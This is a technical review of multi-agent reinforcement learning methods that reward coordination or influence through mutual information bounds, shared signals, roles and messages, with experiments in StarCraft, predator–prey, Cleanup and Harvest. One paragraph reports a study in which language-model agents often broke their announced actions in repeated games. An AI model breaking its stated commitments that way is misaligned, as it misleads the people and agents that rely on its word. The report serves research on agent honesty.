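The bound uses the entropy of the marginal policy, so the algorithm should use $-\ln\tilde\pi_i(a_i\mid s)$, which requires averaging the policy over all possible signals. Kim and colleagues instead use $-\ln\pi_i(a_i\mid s,z)$ for the one signal that the agent received. On average this gives the entropy of the action given the signal, $H(A_i\mid s,z)$, which is never larger than the marginal's entropy, so the lower bound is still valid but looser. Kim and colleagues mention the approximation error and report that the method works well anyway.

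The bound becomes so loose that it can never be positive. Agent $j$'s action is related to agent $i$'s only through the signal, so it cannot reveal more about agent $i$'s action than the signal itself does. The uncertainty that remains given the signal is therefore never larger than the uncertainty that remains given the partner's action:

$$H(A_i\mid s,z)-H(A_i\mid A_j,s)\le 0$$

The L/R game shows the effect, assuming an exact predictor:

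| Joint behaviour | True mutual information | Bound with the marginal's entropy | Bound with the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both ignore the signal and choose at random | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Each follows the signal 94.7% of the time | 0.368 | 0.368 | −0.118 |
| A shared coin fixes both actions | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |

With the shortcut, agents that ignore the signal already reach the maximum. Agents that follow it imperfectly and match in 90% of rounds earn less than agents that choose at random and match in half. The extra entropy bonus pushes agents further towards independent randomness. On average, this version of the bonus therefore gives agents no reason to use the signal. If VM3-AC does better because of the signal, the more likely reason is that a common random input makes the agents explore together, and the task's reward then strengthens the joint actions that work.

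Averaging the policy's probability over the real signal and one other random signal would restore much of the incentive, raising the bound in the coin example from 0 to 0.347. Including the real signal keeps the estimate a lower bound, as including the real action did when averaging over counterfactuals. Using more signals would bring the bound closer to 0.693.

### Acting without the shared signal

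During training, a central program can send every agent the same random signal. Kim and colleagues offer two ways for the agents to act without communicating after training. The agents can run identical random number generators, started from the same seed at the same moment, which works if their clocks stay synchronised. Or each agent can replace the signal with its mean, a zero vector.

When the signal is fixed at its mean, the agents' actions are again independent given the state, but the policies keep what they learned from exploring together. Kim and colleagues illustrate this with two agents that start at (−1, 1) and (1, 1) and have to meet while moving upwards. Each agent's movement is a fixed upward drift plus a learned multiple of the signal, with some noise. Both components of the signal lie between 0 and 0.1. Training made the signal push the left agent to the right and the right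 agent to the left, and the two still met when the signal was fixed at its mean of 0.05. In this simple model, a signal centred on zero would have given no push when fixed at its mean, although a neural network can learn an offset to compensate.

On predator–prey tasks the substitution made almost no difference to the average return over seven training runs:

| Number of predators | Random shared signal | Mean signal |
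|---|---|---|
| 2 | 413 | 409 |
| 3 | 734 | 743 |
| 4 | 1123 | 1147 |

These tasks suit the substitution because every predator sees the positions of all the other predators and the prey. In a fully cooperative game, some fixed value of the signal is always at least as good as a random one, since an average cannot exceed its best case, but that value is not necessarily the mean. If two agents in the L/R game had learned to pick L when the signal is negative and R when it is positive, zero would lie on the boundary, and small differences between their networks could lead them to choose different actions.

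### What the tests of VM3-AC found

Kim and colleagues ran seven training runs, each with a different random seed, on four kinds of task with continuous actions:

- Multi-walker, in which three or four two-legged robots carry a package together. They earn 10 for each unit of distance, and a robot loses 10 if it falls or drops the package.
- Predator–prey, with two, three or four predators and 16 prey. In the version with four, two predators have to catch a prey together.
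- Cooperative treasure collection, with four or five agents that gather treasures and deliver them to the matching bank.
- Cooperative navigation, in which three agents have to cover three landmarks without colliding.

The baselines were MADDPG, a standard method with centralized critics; MA-AC, which is VM3-AC without the signal or the information terms; MAVEN; and the influence reward of Jaques and colleagues with a model of other agents. VM3-AC had the best learning curves in these environments, by an especially large margin with four predators and in multi-walker, where one robot's mistimed step can bring down the others. MAVEN and the influence reward beat MA-AC but not VM3-AC. Kim and colleagues had rebuilt both on top of MA-AC to handle continuous actions, so the comparison does not show how the original versions would rank on the tasks they were designed for.

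They also tested VM3-AC on three maps from StarCraft II, a strategy game in which each agent controls one unit. They made the rewards sparse, giving −0.1 per time step, +10 for each enemy killed, −1 for each ally lost and +200 for winning. VM3-AC beat five other methods, most clearly on the map where three ranged units fight three close-combat units and rewards are rarest.

Kim and colleagues also tested which part of the method mattered. With four predators and with four walkers, VM3-AC did better than a version without the signal, which in turn did better than MA-SAC, a multi-agent soft actor-critic with an entropy bonus. Early in training, VM3-AC's four predators spread out in pairs, while MA-SAC's moved independently. Of the four weights tested on the walking tasks (0, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.15), 0.05 and 0.1 worked well. Across all the continuous tasks, Kim and colleagues chose weights between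 0.05 and 0.2.

In the version without the signal, the agents' actions share no information, so its advantage over MA-SAC cannot come from rewarding coordination. Kim and colleagues attribute the advantage to the predictor's modelling of the other agents. Another possibility is that this version rewarded randomness less than MA-SAC did. With an exact predictor and independent actions, the prediction terms in the value function cancel all but $1/N$ of an agent's own entropy bonus, so with four agents each keeps a quarter of its bonus.

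The experiments don't include MA-SAC with a shared signal but no predictor, which would isolate the effect of the mutual information bonus. The test with a weight of 0 doesn't isolate it either, because it also removes the entropy bonus. The results are good evidence that the full method helps on these tasks and that the signal contributes, but weak evidence that rewarding mutual information does.

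### Rewarding behaviour that reveals the signal

VM3-AC uses the signal as a hidden cause of dependence between actions. Two earlier methods from 2019 reward agents directly when an observer could work out the signal from their actions.

*MAVEN* draws the signal once per episode, so that the agents commit to one joint plan instead of switching plans at every step. It addresses a weakness of QMIX, which trains a value estimate for each agent and combines them on the assumption that each agent's best action doesn't depend on what the others do. In one game with three actions per agent, the best joint action gives a reward of 10.4 and several others give 10. If the agents explore all combinations equally, QMIX estimates the value of the best one at 6.08 and another at 11.87, so the agents choose an action that gives only 10. More exploration can make the result worse, because the combined estimate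 cannot represent the true rewards however much data it has.

In MAVEN a separate network, trained only on the team's return, picks the signal from the starting state. An added term encourages different signals to produce different behaviour. Its bound on the mutual information between the signal and the whole trajectory $\tau$ of states and actions is

$$I(\tau;z)\ge H(z)+\mathbb{E}\big[\ln q(z\mid\tau)\big]$$

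In a ten-step game where the highest possible return is 13, MAVEN's median return over 20 runs was 13 and QMIX's was 10. MAVEN also did substantially better than QMIX on two of the hardest StarCraft maps and about as well on easier ones. On a map with two corridors, the experimenters closed the shorter one after five million steps. MAVEN's agents switched to the longer corridor, while QMIX's did not recover.

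Chen and colleagues' method, Signal Instructed Coordination (SIC), rewards information between the signal and the joint action in the current state:

$$I(\boldsymbol a;z\mid s)\ge H(z)+\mathbb{E}\big[\ln q(z\mid s,\boldsymbol a)\big]$$

The distribution of the shared random signal is fixed in advance, so its entropy is constant and can be dropped from the lower bound. Gradients do not pass easily through randomly sampled actions, so when policies are stochastic, the predictor receives the last hidden layers of the policy networks instead of the actions. This weakens the link to behaviour, because a hidden layer can carry the signal even when the action does not depend on it.

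Signal Instructed Coordination (SIC) was tested on a version of rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two. Each agent chooses Yield or Access, and the four combinations stand for Rock, Paper, Scissors and Well. Well beats only Paper, so a team should play the other three equally often and never play Well. Independent agents cannot do this, because if both sometimes choose Access, they will sometimes play Well, and if one agent never chooses it, the team loses either Paper or Scissors. With a shared signal, the trained agents divided the range of signals into three zones of roughly equal probability, one for each useful combination. In a four-step version, a team with the signal beat a team of independent agents.

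Neither bound rewards coordination as such, because a single agent can reveal the signal alone. In the L/R game with a shared coin:

| Joint behaviour | Information between signal and joint action | Information between the two actions | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both follow the coin | 0.693 | 0.693 | 10 |
| Agent 1 follows the coin, agent 2 always picks L | 0.693 | 0 | 5 |
| Both always pick L | 0 | 0 | 10 |

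The task's reward has to decide which of the revealing behaviours survives.

### How much the information term adds to the signal

MAVEN and SIC both include a test that keeps the signal but removes the information term, which is missing for VM3-AC. On a StarCraft map, removing the term from MAVEN lowered performance when the signal was chosen uniformly at random from 16 possibilities. Without the term, all 16 signals can end up producing the same behaviour.

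SIC's results are less clear. In games of two predators against two prey trained with MADDPG, predators scored 3.07 with MADDPG, 3.14 with the signal alone, and 3.32 with the signal and the information term. Results varied by about ±0.5, so the differences could be due to chance. With four on each side, the scores were 41.3, 39.6 and 42.2 in the same order, with overlapping ranges. In a separate test of 10,000 games from one starting position, SIC's predators caught 3,806 prey and MADDPG's caught 3,068. That test did not include predators with the signal alone.

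A shared signal can also help greatly without an information reward. Danassis, Erden and Faltings (2021), in *Improved Cooperation by Exploiting a Common Signal*, simulated a fishery where overfishing leaves less for everyone. Each of up to 64 agents earned only from its own catch and saw only its own past actions and rewards. The researchers gave the agents a repeating sequence of arbitrary integers, comparable to a date or a clock, and left the rewards and the learning algorithm unchanged. The agents' total earnings rose by 258% on average and by as much as 3,306%, and the range of conditions in which the fish stock survived widened by 46%. The signal allowed agents to fish in turns or leave the stock alone at certain times. Because it was periodic, it could also help even a single agent time its fishing, so some of the gain may come from better timing, not from correlation between agents.

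### Roles instead of shared signals

Agents that share a signal can still all do the same thing. *R3DM* (Goel, Omama and colleagues, 2025) gives each agent its own latent variable, called a role, and rewards the agent for behaving differently in different roles. In the paper's example, with two drones and two burning buildings, a method that infers roles from the past may send both drones to the same fire if they have seen similar things.

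They therefore tie an agent's role $m$ to its future. Writing $h$ for the agent's history, $f$ for its next $k$ steps and $z$ for a learned summary of the role, their bound is

$$I(h,f;m\mid h)\ge\mathbb{E}\left[\ln\frac{p(z\mid e)}{p(z)}\right]+I(f;z\mid h)$$

where $e$ is a network's encoding of the history. A contrastive method similar to InfoNCE raises the first term by grouping agents that have behaved alike. The second splits into how much the role changes the agent's actions and how much it changes what the agent then observes, and each part becomes an intrinsic reward.

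The reward for actions is the KL divergence of the agent's action distribution in its own role from the average of its action distributions over the roles that all agents hold at that moment. This measures how differently the agent would behave in a teammate's role. It is not quite the mutual information in the formula, which averages over the roles the agent itself might have had given its history.

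For observations, the reward compares two learned models of the agent's next observation, only one of which receives the role. The true value of this term should be zero, because a role comes from the agent's own history and affects the world only through the agent's actions. Once the history and the action are known, the role adds no information about the next observation. The reward therefore reflects differences between the two fitted models, and a weight that Goel and colleagues set to favour either varied or predictable behaviour.

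Even so, R3DM performed well. On StarCraft maps and a harder version with random starting positions and unit types, it raised final win rates by up to 20% over the best existing methods, with five training runs each. In two small battles on the harder version, it only matched ACORM, the role-based method it extends. In one battle that Goel and colleagues examined closely, a single unit lured three enemies away while the rest of the team defeated the others. R3DM beat ACORM even without the contrastive step, so the intrinsic rewards seem to contribute.

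R3DM did better with rewards based on one or two predicted steps than with rewards based on five or ten, which Goel and colleagues attribute to prediction errors that build up with each step. Its model predicts an agent's future from that agent's own history, without using its teammates' actions. R3DM therefore encourages agents to differ from one another but doesn't reward them for fitting their actions to their teammates'.

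## Rewarding messages that change what the listener does

A shared random signal can link agents' actions but carries no information about the environment, whereas a message can do both. If agent $i$ sends a symbol at one step and agent $j$ receives it before choosing its next action, the symbol and the action can have positive mutual information without either agent having to act first. Economists call such messages cheap talk, meaning that they don't commit the sender to anything and affect rewards only through what the listener does.

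### The reward for a message

Jaques and colleagues gave each of five agents a small vocabulary of symbols with no preset meaning. At every step each agent picked one symbol, and the other agents received it as an input at the next step. Agent $i$'s reward for its symbol is

$$c_t^i=\sum_{j\ne i}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(a_t^j\mid m_{t-1}^i,s_t^j)\,\|\,p(a_t^j\mid s_t^j)\big)$$

where $m_{t-1}^i$ is the symbol and $s_t^j$ is what agent $j$ observes. This is the earlier influence reward with a symbol in place of agent $i$'s action, so on average each listener's term is the mutual information between the symbol and that listener's next action, given what the listener observes.

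Each agent's network has one output for acting and another for sending symbols. The acting policy learns only from the task's reward, while the message policy learns from $\alpha r^{\text{ext}}+\beta c$, where $\alpha$ weights the task's reward. With the original influence reward, an agent could earn the bonus by getting in another agent's way. Here the bonus directly affects only which symbols an agent sends, not how it moves.

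### Why a listener can ignore useless messages

Jaques and colleagues argue that influence through messages must help the listener. The listener can ignore a symbol, and its acting policy learns only from the task's reward, so it should change its action only when the symbol helps it earn more reward.

In a small game that tests this argument, a prize is behind door L in 70% of rounds and behind door R in the rest. Only the speaker sees where it is. The speaker sends one of two symbols, the listener opens a door, and both receive a reward of 10 if the prize is behind it.

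| Speaker | Listener | Average task reward | Average influence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports the right door | Opens the reported door | 10 | 0.611 |
| Sends symbols at random | Opens the reported door | 5 | 0.693 |
| Sends symbols at random | Always opens L | 7 | 0 |
| Reports the right door | Always opens L | 7 | 0 |

If the listener always opens the reported door, the speaker earns more influence reward from random symbols than from correct reports, because random symbols make the listener's choice more varied. The correction has to come from the listener, which earns 5 by following random symbols and 7 by always opening L. It therefore learns from the task reward to stop following the symbols, and the speaker's influence falls to zero.

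This correction happens only if the listener can earn more by ignoring the symbols than by following them. If the prize were behind each door half the time, following random symbols and ignoring them would both earn 5 on average, so the listener would have no reason to stop following the symbols.

The correction also takes time, so the argument is weaker in one-shot encounters. Suppose the speaker gets a reward of 10 when the listener opens the wrong door. Over many rounds, the listener would learn to ignore the speaker or do the opposite of what it reports. In a single encounter, the listener can only use habits it learned with other speakers, and a false report earns as much influence reward as a correct one. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge this limit, noting that their agents met repeatedly, so a speaker that sent unreliable symbols would lose its influence. Similarly, the theory of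 cheap talk, as summarised in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026), holds that messages can be informative when interests are sufficiently aligned, and that reputation and repeated interaction can make them credible, but that there is always a "babbling" equilibrium in which they carry no information.

Repetition does not always make speakers reliable, however. In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), groups of five language-model agents announced their actions and then acted, over ten rounds. In a game about splitting a restaurant bill, Claude Opus 4.6 broke every announcement in the first round, 6% in the second and 12–28% after that. GPT-5.2 broke 90–100% in all ten rounds. In a game where one agent has to volunteer to take a loss, GPT-5.2's rate of broken announcements rose from 10% to more than 30%. The models were not learning from a reward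 during the games, so the results bear on the effect of reputation rather than on the influence reward.

### The communication experiment

Jaques and colleagues tested the message reward in Cleanup and Harvest. The comparison agents had the same network and channel, but their message policy learned only from the task's reward. Agents with the influence reward learned faster and collected more apples as a group for most of training in both games.

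In Cleanup, the best setting found by the search gave the message policy no task reward ($\alpha=0$), an influence weight of 2.752 and nine symbols. The acting policy still earned apples, so influence alone was enough to train a useful message policy in that game. Because the message policy had nothing to gain from misleading other agents, the result is weak evidence about speakers that could benefit from misleading them. In Harvest, the best setting kept the task reward at full weight, with an influence weight of 4.825 and seven symbols.

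Jaques and colleagues used two kinds of measure to find out how the agents were using the symbols. One of them, speaker consistency, measures how closely an agent's symbols correspond to its own actions. It is the average of two scores. The first is one minus the fraction of the maximum uncertainty about the action that remains once the symbol is known. The second is the same quantity with the symbol and action swapped. For an agent that cleans half the time, harvests half the time and sends the matching one of two symbols in 90% of steps, speaker consistency is $1-0.325/0.693=0.531$. The published formula sums over symbols, actions and agents, and would need to use averages instead to stay between 0 and 1 as intended. Agents with the influence reward scored higher than the comparison agents.

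The score is flawed because it has no counterpart to the marginal. An agent that chooses each action equally often and always sends the same symbol scores 0.5, because its symbol is certain given its action, even though the mutual information between action and symbol is zero.

Instantaneous coordination is the mutual information between one agent's symbol, or its action, and another agent's next action. Jaques and colleagues computed it over all steps and reported the highest value for any pair of agents. The comparison agents showed almost none. Agents with the influence reward showed high instantaneous coordination, but only in steps where influence was at or above its mean. Influence exceeded its mean in fewer than 10% of steps. Jaques and colleagues interpret this as selective listening, in which listeners react only when a symbol is useful. That fits the data, but the high coordination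 is partly a result of how the steps were selected, since a step counts as influential when the symbol shifts the listener's action.

They also sampled 100 training conditions, which differed in settings and random seeds, and compared how much agents were influenced with how much task reward they earned. The correlation was 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. Agents that reacted more to messages tended to do better, as one would expect if the messages helped them. But influence accounts for about 45% of the variation in reward in Cleanup and 12% in Harvest, and some settings may produce agents that learn everything better, including how to use messages. The correlation fits both explanations, but changing the messages and observing what happens can separate them.

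### Informative messages that nobody uses

*On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes positive signalling, where an agent's messages depend on what it observes or does, from positive listening, where messages change what the recipient does. In its experiments, two agents see a table of payoffs, send each other one symbol and then act. The payoffs are random and change every round, and the agents' interests only partly coincide.

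The agents' symbols came to predict their own actions, which looks like communication. Lowe and colleagues then replaced every symbol with a random one before the other agent received it, so that messages could not possibly help. The table gives speaker consistency, which they measure as the mutual information between an agent's symbol and its own action:

| Version | 2 actions each | 4 actions each | 8 actions each |
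|---|---|---|---|
| Normal channel | 0.202 | 0.510 | 0.541 |
| Random symbols delivered instead | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.597 |
| Message output never trained | 0.171 | 0.428 | 0.686 |
| Separate networks for acting and sending | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.020 |

Scrambling the symbols made no clear difference. The correlation between symbols and actions came from the network's structure. The message and action outputs share layers that learn to separate situations by the action they call for, so even an untrained message output tends to send different symbols before different actions. With separate networks, the correlation almost disappeared. The same thing happened when agents played repeatedly and remembered the last five rounds.

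Lowe and colleagues found that listeners barely reacted to the symbols they received. They measured this with the causal influence of communication (CIC), which is how much the listener's action probabilities change when the symbol changes and everything else is held fixed. Their published values start at the logarithm of the number of symbols rather than at zero, so the influence is the excess over that floor. With two actions each, the average excess was 0.022 nats, and in 89% of games the value was within 2% of the floor. With eight actions each, the value was that close in 99.9% of games. The listener could already see the payoffs, and a separate predictor guessed the other agent's action about as well without the symbol as with it.

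Jaques and colleagues' agents also share layers between acting and sending messages, so some of their speaker consistency is probably a by-product of this. The comparison agents had the same structure but lower speaker consistency, so the shared layers cannot explain all of it.

Lowe and colleagues also criticise instantaneous coordination because it averages over situations. Suppose a speaker always announces its action correctly, and the listener does best to match it in half the rounds and to do the opposite in the other half. Over all rounds, the listener's action is independent of the announcement, so the measure is zero even though the listener uses every message. The measure can also be positive when the listener ignores the messages. If speaker and listener both follow a lamp, for example, the speaker's symbol predicts the listener's action. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with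 Communication-Constrained Priors* (2025) defines the information between a message and the recipient's action without conditioning on what the recipient observes, which leaves it open to both errors.

### Separate incentives for speaker and listener

Agents can also fail to use a channel that would help them. In the prize game, suppose the speaker reports the right door slightly more often than not. Always opening L already earns 7, so the listener should ignore the reports unless they are right more than 70% of the time. But if the listener ignores them, the speaker has no reason to become more reliable. *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues, 2019) describes this problem and adds that the usual bonus for random exploration makes it worse by pushing the speaker's symbols towards randomness.

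The influence reward does not get the speaker out of the trap, since it is zero while the listener ignores everything. Eccles and colleagues therefore add one incentive for each side. The speaker's term raises the mutual information between its symbol and its own history of observations and actions:

$$I(M;X)=H(M)-H(M\mid X)$$

No variational posterior is needed, because the speaker's policy gives the exact probability of each symbol, and averaging these probabilities over a batch estimates the marginal. Maximising mutual information directly worked badly, because the best solutions choose one symbol with certainty in every situation. The gradient becomes infinite at these solutions, and there is no gradual path between some of them. Eccles and colleagues instead aim for a moderate level of randomness in the speaker's choice of symbol in each situation, typically half the maximum.

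The listener's term rewards it for reacting to messages. A second version of its policy, with zeros in place of all past messages, learns to predict what the listener would do without them. The loss favours a large difference between the two policies. This removes the safeguard that Jaques and colleagues relied on, since the listener is now rewarded for reacting even to useless symbols. Eccles and colleagues accept that most ways of reacting are unhelpful. They want the agents to start using the channel, so that the task's reward can then shape how they use it.

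They tested the terms on two cooperative tasks. In one, speaker and listener each see a handwritten digit, the speaker sends one of 20 symbols, and the listener has to give the sum. In Treasure Hunt, one agent can see treasure at the bottom of one of four tunnels but cannot reach it, and the other can reach it but has to search. The table gives the share of 50 training runs that beat what agents can achieve without communicating:

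| Added incentive | Digit sums | Treasure Hunt | Average final reward in Treasure Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 28% | 12.45 |
| Listening | 88% | 64% | 13.94 |
| Signalling | 98% | 84% | 14.22 |
| Both | 100% | 94% | 15.14 |

Like Jaques and colleagues, Eccles and colleagues rewarded the speaker for influencing the listener. This failed in all 50 runs on digit sums and brought no significant gain in Treasure Hunt. Their explanation, which the prize game illustrates, is that the most influential way to send symbols to a fixed listener has no connection to what the speaker sees. It is less clear why the reward worked for Jaques and colleagues in Cleanup and Harvest. Shared layers may have helped by linking symbols to the speaker's behaviour from the start, which couldn't happen in the digit task, where the speaker only sends symbols. But the speaker in Treasure Hunt also moves, so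 this can't be the whole explanation.

The Treasure Hunt messages did change behaviour. When Eccles and colleagues replaced the messages with the symbol that most strongly indicated one tunnel, the searching agent in a typical run reached that tunnel in 36 steps on average instead of 101. But the agents often settled on a poor code, such as reporting on only one tunnel and leaving the searcher to check the others.

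Later work made speakers informative in other ways. In *Inference-Based Deterministic Messaging For Multi-Agent Communication* (2021), Bhatt and Buro have the speaker send the symbol $m$ that makes its situation $s$ easiest to infer, which is the one with the largest $p(m\mid s)/p(m)$. The logarithm of that ratio is the pointwise mutual information, so the speaker maximises it when choosing a symbol instead of earning it as a reward. In a message game based on a payoff table from Claus and Boutilier, the speaker and listener reached the best joint behaviour within about 300 episodes. In *Learning to Ground Multi-Agent Communication with Autoencoders* (2021), agents send a compressed description of what they observe. In a game about opening doors in order, adding a communication channel raised their reward by 0.807, against 0.552 with Eccles and colleagues' incentives and no gain with reinforcement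 learning alone.

### A bound on the listener's choice

The methods described so far either reward the speaker or add terms that each agent computes from its own policy. *Learning Nearly Decomposable Value Functions Via Communication Minimization* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) introduces NDQ, which instead trains messages with a variational bound. NDQ extends QMIX by making each agent's value estimate also depend on messages. Each message is a short list of numbers that an encoder produces from the sender's history.

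The encoder tries to maximise

$$I(A_j;M_{ij}\mid T_j,M_{(-i)j})-\beta H(M_{ij})$$

where $M_{ij}$ is the message from agent $i$ to agent $j$, $T_j$ is agent $j$'s own history, and $M_{(-i)j}$ are the messages it gets from everyone else. The first term is what the message reveals about agent $j$'s choice beyond what agent $j$ already has to go on. A predictor $q(a_j\mid T_j,M_j)$, which sees agent $j$'s history and all its incoming messages, supplies the lower bound in the usual way:

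$$I(A_j;M_{ij}\mid T_j,M_{(-i)j})\ge H(A_j\mid T_j,M_{(-i)j})+\mathbb{E}\big[\ln q(a_j\mid T_j,M_j)\big]$$

Wang and colleagues then drop the entropy. This does less harm here than when agents receive the bound as a reward, because the loss trains only the encoder and the dropped entropy describes agent $j$'s choice without agent $i$'s message. The remaining term trains the encoder to send messages that make agent $j$'s choice predictable from agent $j$'s own inputs.

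The second term keeps messages short. Wang and colleagues replace the entropy with an upper bound, the KL divergence of the message's distribution from a standard Gaussian. With the variance fixed at 1, a component with mean $\mu$ adds $\mu^2/2$ to the divergence, so the means of components that don't help the listener shrink towards zero, and the sender can leave those components out.

In one test, three sensors had to scan targets in pairs, and the first could not see whether the more valuable target had appeared. QMIX earned a reward of 12.5 per step, while the best policy would earn 15. With $\beta=0.001$, NDQ learned to send a single number from the third sensor to the first, and it still performed optimally when 80% of messages were cut. With $\beta=1$ it sent nothing, and with $\beta=0.00001$ it also sent a redundant message. On six StarCraft maps where units could see only a short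 distance, NDQ beat both QMIX and a version of QMIX with an attention-based channel. NDQ's win rate changed little when 80% of its messages were cut but fell sharply when all of them were.

Lowe and colleagues warn against reading too much into that last kind of test, since a network may fail just because its inputs are unfamiliar. This objection is weaker for NDQ, because it replaces missing numbers with zeros and trains useless ones to stay near zero. It is also hard to attribute the gain over the attention-based channel to the information term alone, because the two methods build messages differently.

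*Learning Communication Skills in Multi-task Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* uses a lower bound on the mutual information between a message and the sender's own action. This is close to training for speaker consistency, which Lowe and colleagues showed can be high even when other agents ignore the messages. In this method, the recipients' learning also trains the messages, which gives the messages another way to become useful.

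### Influence without benefit

*In-Context Reinforcement Learning via Communicative World Models* (Martinez, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced CORAL, in which one agent learns to predict the environment and sends messages to another that acts. The acting agent learns from the task's reward, which the sender never receives. One term in the sender's loss favours messages that shift the acting agent's action probabilities, weighted by an estimate of whether the shift helps. Without this term, the acting agent learned more slowly and in some environments ended with lower rewards.

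Martinez and colleagues also trained an acting agent on random messages, which produced the highest influence scores of all but no benefit. This seems to contradict the argument that a listener trained on the task's reward learns to ignore useless messages. The scores may be high partly because the measure compares the agent's behaviour with its behaviour on an all-zero message, rather than with its average behaviour over the messages it normally gets. An agent that has seen only random messages may react strongly to zeros because they are unfamiliar.

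*Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026) distinguishes a message's influence from its benefit in language-model agents that exchange internal representations instead of text. The test replaces a message with one about a different example, then measures how far the recipient's predictions move and whether its answers get better or worse. In one setting, the channel relayed the sender's content faithfully, but the recipient's performance fell.

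## Experiments in social dilemmas

Agents that earn a bonus for influencing each other may still cooperate badly if each gains by defecting. Researchers have tested this mainly in the games Cleanup and Harvest, where agents collect apples that keep growing only if the group looks after them. Jaques and colleagues reported large gains from their influence reward in both games. Cuervo and Alzate found gains in a similar game with a related method. Later comparisons by other researchers mostly found small gains or none.

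### The two games

*Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (Wei, Ogura and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard rules, under which an episode lasts 1,000 steps and each agent sees a square of 15 by 15 cells around itself.

Cleanup takes place on a grid of 20 by 25 cells, with a river on one side and an orchard on the other. As waste builds up in the river, apples grow more slowly, and above a certain level of waste they stop growing. Agents remove waste with a short-range beam, so they have to leave the orchard to clean, and they earn no reward for cleaning. In Harvest, on a grid of 24 by 26 cells, the chance that an apple grows back depends on how many other apples remain within three cells. If none remain, no apple will grow there again. In both games an agent can also fire a beam at another agent, which reduces the shooter's reward by 1 and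 the target's by 50.

*Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (Kong, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses a more precise definition of a social dilemma, from earlier work by Hughes and colleagues. Defecting must earn an agent more reward than cooperating in at least one of two situations: when few others cooperate (fear) or when most others do (greed). In Cleanup the motive to defect is greed, because an agent does best by staying in the orchard while the others clean. *SocialJax* (2025), a collection of fast versions of such games, shows that the motive in Harvest can be fear, because an agent gains nothing by holding back if its neighbour will take the last apple in a patch anyway.

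People who play Cleanup face the same conflict. In *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025), participants who contributed more than the rest of their group collected fewer apples, but groups that contributed more earned more. None of the frontier language models tested in *OpenSocialJax* (2026) fully solved its new version of either Cleanup or Harvest. In Harvest, every model except Claude Opus 5.5 scored close to a baseline that harvests greedily.

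### Rewarding influential actions

Jaques and colleagues trained groups of five agents, each with its own network, using A3C, a standard policy-gradient algorithm. They compared plain A3C agents with agents that received the influence reward. A third group, the "visible actions" agents, could see what all the others had just done but received no influence reward. This group served as a control because influence through actions requires agents to see each other's actions, and seeing them could help even without the reward.

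The best settings for each method were chosen by random search, and the reported results come from five training runs with different random seeds. The weight on the influence reward rose gradually, over 140 million steps in the best settings for both games, so the influence agents sometimes took longer to start improving. In the best setting for Cleanup, one of the five agents was an influencer, and the agents it influenced also received the bonus. In the best setting for Harvest, three agents were influencers, and only they received the bonus.

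Seeing others' actions helped, but the agents with the influence reward eventually collected significantly more apples in both games. Jaques and colleagues then repeated the comparison with the message reward and with agents that compute influence from their own model of other agents. The table gives the final collective reward, summed over all five agents. Inequity aversion is an earlier method that penalises agents when their rewards differ too much from the rest of the group's.

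| Agents | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Plain A3C | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity aversion | 275 | 750 |
| Influence through actions | 190 | 1073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence from a model of other agents | 392 | 588 |

Every version of the influence reward beat plain A3C in both games, by 21% to 340%, but none beat inequity aversion in both. The agents with a model of others did best in Cleanup, but in Harvest they scored well below inequity aversion and only somewhat above plain A3C. Jaques and colleagues write that this version surpassed the previous best results, but it did so only in Cleanup. They took the inequity aversion scores from the earlier publication instead of rerunning the method. Still, the influence reward does not require agents to see each other's rewards, as inequity aversion does.

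To find out how the reward helped, Jaques and colleagues looked at what high-scoring agents did. In one Cleanup run, the single influencer moved only when going after an apple and otherwise stood still, while the other agents wandered about waiting for apples to appear. Agents further away could therefore infer from its movement that there was an apple they couldn't see, and an agent cleaning the river could infer from its stillness that no apples had grown yet. This simple code is a plausible account of how influence could help a group in Cleanup, but it rests on a few selected episodes, and the researchers did not measure how much of the gain came from the code.

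### The box test

Jaques and colleagues also built a small environment to check that the reward worked as intended. One agent starts inside a closed box, and the other can either open it or collect apples, which never run out. After training, plain A3C agents never opened the box, while agents with the influence reward opened it in 88% of episodes, usually within the first few steps. The influence reward spiked when the box opened.

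The test shows that the reward can lead an agent to help another when its own task reward gives it no reason to. But the conditions were very favourable: the agent lost little by opening the box, because the apples were inexhaustible, and the most influential action available was also the most helpful one. The reward was compared only with plain A3C, and other bonuses might also have worked. For example, an agent rewarded for surprising observations might have opened the box to see what happened.

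### When collective reward is misleading

A group can collect many apples without cooperating. Jaques and colleagues also trained agents that valued every other agent's reward at 85% of their own. These agents collected more apples in both games but shared them very unequally. In every Cleanup group that scored more than 20 points, at least one agent had a return of zero or less.

In some Harvest runs, one agent never learned to collect apples, and the group's total reward was then very high because the apples were easier to sustain with one fewer competitor. Jaques and colleagues excluded every such run, as Hughes and colleagues had done. Otherwise, a failure to learn would have counted as a success. But the exclusions mean some Harvest results may rest on fewer than five runs, and the paper doesn't give the number excluded for each method.

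Agents can produce the same effect deliberately. *Gossip Agents* (2026) describes an earlier finding from a version of Harvest in which the beam temporarily removes its target from the game instead of fining it. Agents learned to use the beam to reduce the number of active harvesters. This left enough apples for the rest, so the field survived even though no agent had learned restraint.

Jaques and colleagues also multiplied the collective reward by a measure of equality (one minus the Gini coefficient) that equals 1 when all agents earn the same. The influence agents still scored highest in both games, so their advantage probably did not come from a few agents doing well at the others' expense.

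### How much five runs can show

Jaques and colleagues report 99.5% confidence intervals. For five independent runs, such an interval should extend about 2.5 standard deviations on each side of the average, so if two intervals don't overlap, the difference is very large. However, they computed the intervals within a sliding window of 200 steps, and it is unclear from their description whether they counted each step as a separate observation. If they did, the intervals would be too narrow, because neighbouring steps of the same run are not independent.

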